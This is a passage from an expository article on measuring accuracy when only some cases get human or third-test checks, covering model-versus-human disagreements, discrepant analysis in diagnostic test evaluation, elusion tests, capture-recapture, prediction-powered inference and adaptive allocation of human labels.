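If the system adopts the human answer, the expected gain in accuracy from asking a person is the probability that only the human is right minus the probability that only the model is right. Suppose people and a model disagree on 40% of one kind of yes-or-no question, and each is right in half of those cases. Asking people about 100 such questions adds no correct answers on average. If they disagree on only 10% of another kind, but people are right in nine out of ten of those cases, asking about 100 questions adds eight correct answers on average.

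The pairs of chatbot replies are a real example. The panels and Sonnet disagreed on about 40% of both the nearly identical pairs and the others, so predicted disagreement could not have separated the two groups. But using the panels' answers instead of Sonnet's would gain 17 correct answers on the nearly identical pairs and lose 47 on the others. Using the panels' answers only for the nearly identical pairs would settle 117 of the 170 disputes correctly, compared with 100 for Sonnet alone and 70 for the panels alone.

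If an arbitrator settles the disputes, a group of questions on which each side wins half of them becomes worth checking. An operator could also multiply each expected gain by the severity of the errors that checking would prevent, since preventing one dangerous action by a robot may be worth more than correcting many poor choices between chatbot replies.

Shi and colleagues tried to predict the gain directly, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model whose internal activity they could read. They trained a simple predictor on 794 questions for which they knew whether Qwen and the people had answered correctly. The predictor used Qwen's internal activity from before Qwen answered to estimate how much better or worse a person would do.

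On the test questions, the predictor chose people 95.8% of the time. Compared with always using people, choosing Qwen for the rest gained 36 correct answers and lost 23, a net gain of 13. The predictor beat both Qwen and people on the reasoning and deception questions, but not on any of the other six datasets.

Even the gain on the reasoning questions came from broad differences between types of question. The predictor chose people for all 31 questions about what a pronoun referred to and for 48 of 50 about cartoon captions, but it chose Qwen for 34 of the 54 truth-teller puzzles. Within each type, it did no better than always using whichever was more accurate. An operator could have made the same choice by testing people and Qwen on a sample of each type.

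## Medical tests: measuring accuracy when only disagreements are rechecked

The study of AI behaviour could count shared errors because every question had a known answer. A laboratory evaluating a new test for an infection often has only an older test to compare it with, and the older test also makes mistakes, so when the two results differ, either could be wrong.

Laboratories long used discrepant analysis to evaluate new tests. They ran the new test and an existing one on every sample, ran a third test on the samples where the first two disagreed, and calculated the new test's accuracy from the corrected results. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (Rönn, Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues, 2019) explains why this seemed necessary for chlamydia and gonorrhoea. Evaluators expected newer genetic tests to find infections that existing tests missed. When an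 existing test was the standard, each extra infection counted as a false positive unless a third test confirmed it.

Discrepant analysis uses a third test to settle only the cases where two tests disagree. It can correct individual patients' results, but it gives a misleading measure of accuracy.

### How shared misses drop out of the count

Suppose 100 patients have an infection. Both tests find 75 of them, each test finds another 5 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 15. The new test finds 80 of the 100, so its true sensitivity is 80%.

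The laboratory then rechecks the ten disagreements with a perfect third test, which confirms all ten infections. This brings the known infections to 85. The new test found 80 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%. The 15 infections that both tests missed count as correct negative results.

Rechecking made almost no difference here. Measured against the old test alone, the new test found 75 of 80 infections, which is also 94%. Both calculations leave out the same 15 patients, so their agreement doesn't show that the figure is right.

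The bias depends on how many errors the tests share. If their errors had been independent, both tests would have missed only 4 of the 100 infections, and the sensitivity after rechecking would have been 80 out of 96, or 83%.

### The ProPneumo-1 evaluation

Higgins, Lombos and colleagues (2009) evaluated ProPneumo-1, a commercial genetic test for two bacteria that cause pneumonia, in *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay*. For one of the bacteria, *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, they compared it with an older genetic test on 58 stored samples. ProPneumo-1 was positive for 10 of the older test's 11 positives and negative for 45 of its 47 negatives. That gave a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity, the share of uninfected patients with a negative result, of 96%.

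The two tests disagreed on three samples, and a third test matched ProPneumo-1 each time. Higgins and colleagues then reported 100% sensitivity and specificity, and their abstract gives only the results after rechecking. With 11 positive samples, reclassifying one result changes the sensitivity by nine percentage points.

They ran the third test on every sample, including those where the first two agreed. But they accepted whatever result two of the three tests gave, so the third test could not correct an error the first two shared. The published totals also don't match, with 58 samples before rechecking and 57 after.

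The third test was also genetic, so it could fail for the same reasons as ProPneumo-1. The older method for detecting the other bacterium, *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, was to grow it in a culture. Four samples had grown it but were negative on both genetic tests. Higgins and colleagues suggest that the DNA had broken down during up to ten years of frozen storage and repeated thawing. If so, the patients had been infected, but they counted as uninfected under the two-out-of-three rule. Reported sensitivity for this bacterium rose from 95% to 100%.

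Evaluations of a genetic test for stomach and bowel infections use similar arbiters. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* warns that these arbiters are not independent of the new test and can be expected to favour it. They generally agreed with the new test when it alone was positive, but more often agreed with the older methods when only those were positive.

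### Hadgu's criticism and the defenders' reply

In the 1990s, Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticised discrepant analysis because the new test's own results affect which patients get rechecked, and therefore the standard used to judge the test. The corrections can also remove apparent errors by the new test but never add any, as in audits that check only a coding model's failures.

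Defenders replied that leaving the old test's errors uncorrected could be worse, because it can make a good new test look poor. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test with a true sensitivity of 98% that appears to have only 67.1%, because the method it is compared with makes mistakes.

The defence of rechecking only disagreements is strongest for specificity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have chlamydia. Culture finds 60 of them, a genetic test finds the same 60 and another 30, and neither gives any false alarms. With culture as the standard, the 30 extra infections look like false alarms, so the genetic test's specificity appears to be 96.8% when it is 100%. Rechecking the disagreements corrects this, but the genetic test's sensitivity still appears to be 100% when it is 90%, because both tests missed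 the other ten infections.

*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green et al., 1998) compared discrepant analysis with culture alone for evaluating chlamydia tests. It concluded that the bias in specificity after discrepant analysis was small, and generally smaller than with culture alone. This supports using discrepant analysis to estimate specificity under particular conditions, but doesn't address the objection about infections that both tests miss.

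### What the US regulator recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the practice in non-binding guidance for companies that submit new tests for approval. The guidance, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), calls discrepant analysis "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect standard.

It gives an example with 220 patients, of whom 51 have the disease. The new and old tests agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong on seven of them. They disagree on the other nine, and a perfect third test shows that the new test was right on eight of these. After this correction, the new test appears to agree with the standard on 219 of the 220 patients. Its sensitivity appears to be 97.8% but is really 86.3%.

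The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. About half of the nine flips would favor the new test, raising agreement from 95.9% to about 98%. An improvement after rechecking is therefore no evidence that the new test is accurate.

As with two models, rechecking only the disagreements shows which test is right more often but not how accurate either one is. To measure accuracy, a company also has to recheck at least some of the patients on whom the tests agreed. If no good third test exists, the guidance recommends publishing the original comparison and describing the results as agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity.

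Agreement accurately describes how often two tests match, but it is a limited measure because it depends on how common the disease is. In the FDA's example, the new test is positive for 90.9% of the patients who test positive on the old one. With four times as many healthy patients and no change in either test, that figure falls to 76.8%, because more of the old test's positives are false.

### Reporting both sets of figures

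Manufacturers still recheck disagreements, but some recent evaluations report the recheck results separately from the main accuracy figures. Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, compared a genetic test for joint infections with culture on 1,544 samples. They reported a sensitivity of 90.5% without adjusting it for the rechecks, which they listed separately. Further tests confirmed that 76 of 79 apparent false alarms were real detections. Of 20 apparent misses, 14 were confirmed as real, two were culture errors, and four remained unresolved.

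These rechecks are useful to a hospital because they show that when this panel finds a microbe that culture did not, the microbe is probably there. But the hospital can't learn from them how many infections both methods missed.

In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues, 2026), the panel was initially positive for 85.4% of the samples that were positive on the comparison tests. After rechecking, this rose to 95.3%. Apparent misses fell from 38 to 11, mainly because further tests on those samples were negative. But at least five of the reclassified samples had also tested positive on another laboratory test, so some of the original misses may have been real.

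Other evaluations have switched to a standard called patient infection status, which counts a person as infected if enough tests on samples from one or more parts of the body are positive. Rönn and colleagues explain that this can have the same flaw as discrepant analysis, because some of the positive results that define an infection may come from the test being evaluated. They judged the definition to have a high risk of bias in eight of the nine studies they reviewed.

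### Checking some of the agreed cases

The direct remedy is to run the third test on a random sample of the agreed cases too, and weight each result by how many patients it represents. Hawkins and colleagues worked out how to calculate accuracy and its margin of error from such a sample. Their invented example uses a perfect third test on 200 patients from each of the four combinations of results.

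| New test | Old test | Patients | Diseased among the 200 checked | Estimated total diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 190 | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 30 | 60 |

The new test found about 1,950 of an estimated 2,040 diseased patients, a sensitivity of 95.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. This estimate took 800 uses of the perfect test. Comparing the new test directly with the perfect one would have taken about 1,450 uses for the same precision.

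The next table compares three ways of calculating sensitivity in this example and the two earlier ones. The last column gives the true value, except in the last row, where it gives the estimate that includes agreed cases.

| Example | Old test as the standard | After rechecking disagreements only | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 infected patients | 93.8% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| The FDA's 220 patients | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
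| Hawkins and colleagues' 3,000 patients | 90.0% | 98.6% | 95.6% |

In the first two examples, rechecking only the disagreements moved the estimate further from the correct figure. In the third, it moved the estimate closer, because 170 of the new test's 200 apparent misses were false alarms by the old test. Hawkins and colleagues stress that neither method is always less biased. A laboratory can't tell whether rechecking only the disagreements has improved its estimate unless it also checks some cases where the two tests agree.

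### When shared errors are rare

A random audit gives the right answer on average, but a small one can be far off. Suppose the 100 infected patients from the first example are among 1,000 patients, and neither test gives false alarms. Both tests are negative for 915 patients, including 15 infected patients whom both tests missed. The laboratory checks each of the 915 with a probability of one in ten, or about 92 checks in total, and counts each infection it finds as ten.

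| Missed infections found | Probability | Estimated total infections | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 85 | 94% |
| 1 | 34% | 95 | 84% |
| 2 | 27% | 105 | 76% |
| 3 | 13% | 115 | 70% |
| 4 or more | 6% | 125 or more | 64% or less |

About one audit in five finds nothing and gives the same misleading 94% as discrepant analysis. Checking one patient in three would take about 305 checks, and the estimate would still typically fall between about 72% and 90%.

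The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of errors found than on the number of checks. When errors are rare, the margin of error is roughly twice the estimate divided by the square root of the number of errors found. With 16 errors, the true number could be about 50% above or below the estimate. At the error rate in this example, finding 16 errors in a much larger group of patients would take nearly 1,000 checks.

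An audit that finds no errors gives an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. For 92 checks with no errors, the limit is about 3.3%. Up to 30 of the 915 patients could therefore have infections that were missed, and the sensitivity could be as low as 70%.

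It takes about 3,000 checks that find no errors to show that fewer than one in 1,000 cases where the first two tests agree is wrong. This assumes that the third test, used as the check, detects every error. If it detects only half of the infections that the first two missed, the upper limit on the error rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of cases checked.

### Sampling the documents that a search discarded

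Lawyers face the same problem when they search a company's files for evidence. In a large lawsuit, software may sort a million documents, and people read only those it marks as probably relevant. Relevant documents that the software wrongly discards would otherwise go unread, so lawyers also read a random sample of the discarded documents. US lawyers call this check an elusion test.

Suppose the search finds 50,000 relevant documents and discards 900,000. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find six relevant ones, or 0.4%. At that rate, the search would have discarded about 3,600 relevant documents and found about 93% of the relevant material. Because the reviewers found only six, the true figure could plausibly be between 86% and 97%.

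A search can miss most of the relevant documents even when the error rate among the discarded documents is low. If the search had found only 2,000 relevant documents, the same 0.4% error rate would mean that it had missed nearly two thirds of all the relevant documents. Similarly, in content moderation, a tiny error rate among the posts that a platform leaves up can amount to more violations than the platform removes.

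The reviewers' judgement can also affect the result. Someone who knows that the software rejected every document in the pile may expect to find nothing. Mixing in some documents that the software kept, without telling reviewers which they are, reduces this problem.

### Estimating shared misses from the overlap

Capture-recapture estimates the number of shared misses without any extra checks. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark 80 fish, release them, and later catch another 80. If 64 of the second catch have marks, the first catch included about 80% of the fish, so the lake holds about 100. In general, the estimate is

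first catch × second catch / number caught both times.

Two medical tests can take the place of the two catches. If their errors are independent and each finds 80 of 100 infections, about 64 infections will be found by both, and the formula correctly gives 100. But in the original example, both tests found the same 75. The formula then gives 80 × 80 / 75, or about 85 infections. This implies that less than one infection was missed by both tests, when the actual number was 15.

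The estimate is too low because the tests tend to miss the same patients. If an infection leaves little genetic material in a sample, for instance, both tests may miss it. The large overlap in what they find then looks like evidence that few infections remain undetected. In the FDA's example, 44 diseased patients tested positive on the new test, 40 on the old one, and 39 on both, so the formula gives 45 diseased patients instead of the true 51.

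Models and people usually share more errors than chance would produce, so a capture-recapture estimate of shared misses is best treated as a rough minimum. The real number is probably higher even when the estimate is already large, and an estimate near zero is little reassurance. The estimate would be too high if two judges each tended to find what the other missed.

Latent class models, a more elaborate method, estimate every test's accuracy from the pattern of results across tests. Many of these models also assume that the tests' errors are independent, which Hawkins and colleagues call highly questionable in most cases. Newer versions allow errors to correlate, but the FDA warns that different models can fit the same results equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy. Checking some of the cases where the tests agree provides the information that these models have to assume.

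### Prediction-powered inference: many model answers and a few human ones

A random audit of human labels ignores the model's answers to all the cases that people didn't check. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. Its estimate of an average is

average model answer over all cases + average of (human answer − model answer) over the checked cases.

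Suppose a model labels 100,000 posts and marks 12% as breaking the rules. People check a random 1,000 of them and mark 9%, while the model marked 11% of the same posts. The model's figure is two points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all 100,000 posts is 12% minus two points, or 10%.

The less often the model and the people disagree, the greater the gain in precision. If they gave different answers on 40 of the 1,000 posts, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of 9% with a margin of about 1.8 points, and reaching 1.2 points would take about 2,070 human labels.

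The checked posts have to come from a random sample that includes posts on which people and the model agree. In this example, the model wrongly marked 30 of the 40 disputed posts as violations and missed violations in the other ten. If people had checked only those 40, the average correction would have been −50 percentage points, and the formula would have given −38% as the share of posts that break the rules.

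The method also treats the human answers as correct. If people and the model both miss the same kind of violation, posts with that violation add nothing to the correction, and the estimate stays too low. To detect these errors, a more reliable judge, such as a specialist with more time, has to review at least part of the sample.

A later version, PPI++, multiplies every model answer in the formula by a number λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human answers. The analyst uses the checked cases to choose the λ that minimizes the remaining variation, which limits the harm from a bad model. In a simulation by Ye and colleagues with 2,000 human labels, this correction reduced the error by about a third compared with human labels alone.

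### Active statistical inference: checking risky cases more often

Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, checks every case with the same probability. Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès proposed active statistical inference in 2024, which checks a case more often if the model is likely to be wrong about it. If p is a case's probability of being checked, the estimate is the average over all cases of

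model answer + (human answer − model answer) / p,

where the second part counts as zero for unchecked cases. This is the inverse-probability weighting of active learning theory, applied to the model's errors. To get the most from a fixed number of equally costly checks, p should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared error.

In the infection example, suppose 100 of the 915 patients who tested negative twice have symptoms, and 10 of the 15 missed infections are among them. The expected error rate is about 16 times as high for patients with symptoms, so the laboratory should check them about four times as often. It could check 30% of them and 7.5% of the others, about 91 checks in total. A purely random audit would need about 137 checks to estimate the number of missed infections equally well.

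Disagreement within a committee of models can also set these probabilities, as long as agreed cases keep some chance of being checked.

### An algorithm that learns where to spend human checks

An organisation that monitors many things at once also has to divide its human labels between them. The ideal division follows a 1934 rule by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, but it depends on how much variation remains in each task, which is usually unknown at the start. The April 2026 algorithm by Ye and colleagues, TRD-UCB, learns that variation while it collects labels. In a survey where a model predicts people's answers, it works like this:

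1. Collect three human answers to every question.
2. For each question, find the best λ and calculate A, the variance that remains in the human answers after using the model's predictions.
3. Add a bonus to A for uncertainty, which is larger for questions with few answers.
4. Calculate importance × (A + bonus) / (cost × n²) for each question, where n is the number of human answers so far.
5. Collect another human answer to the question with the highest score, update the figures, and repeat until the budget runs out.

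The score measures how much one more answer to a question would help, relative to the cost of that answer. If a question has n answers with variance A, the variance of its estimate is A/n, and one more answer reduces this by about A/n². For example, if two questions have ten answers each, with variances of 4 and 1, another answer reduces the variance of the first estimate by about 0.04 and that of the second by about 0.01.

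The bonus prevents the algorithm from neglecting a question that looked easy by chance. If the model happens to predict the first three people's answers perfectly, A is zero, and without the bonus the question might never get another answer. The algorithm chooses only which question gets the next answer and draws respondents at random from the target population, so it doesn't favour people whose answers differ from the model's.

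In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 labels, TRD-UCB's division of labels gave an expected error 3.4% above the ideal, compared with 36.4% for an equal split. TRD-UCB matched the actual error of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels. Ye and colleagues also proved that, for averages, the gap between the method's error and the ideal shrinks much faster than the error itself as the budget grows.

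On the real survey of 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5% because an equal split was already within about 10% of the ideal. The AI's predictions were also of limited use because, for 21 of the questions, it predicted the same answer for everyone and so could not help explain why people's answers differed.

Some of the remaining variation came from people changing their answers from one survey to the next, which even a much better model could not have predicted. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, people's answers matched their own earlier answers at 0.82 on average, and the model's predictions matched people's answers at 0.76.
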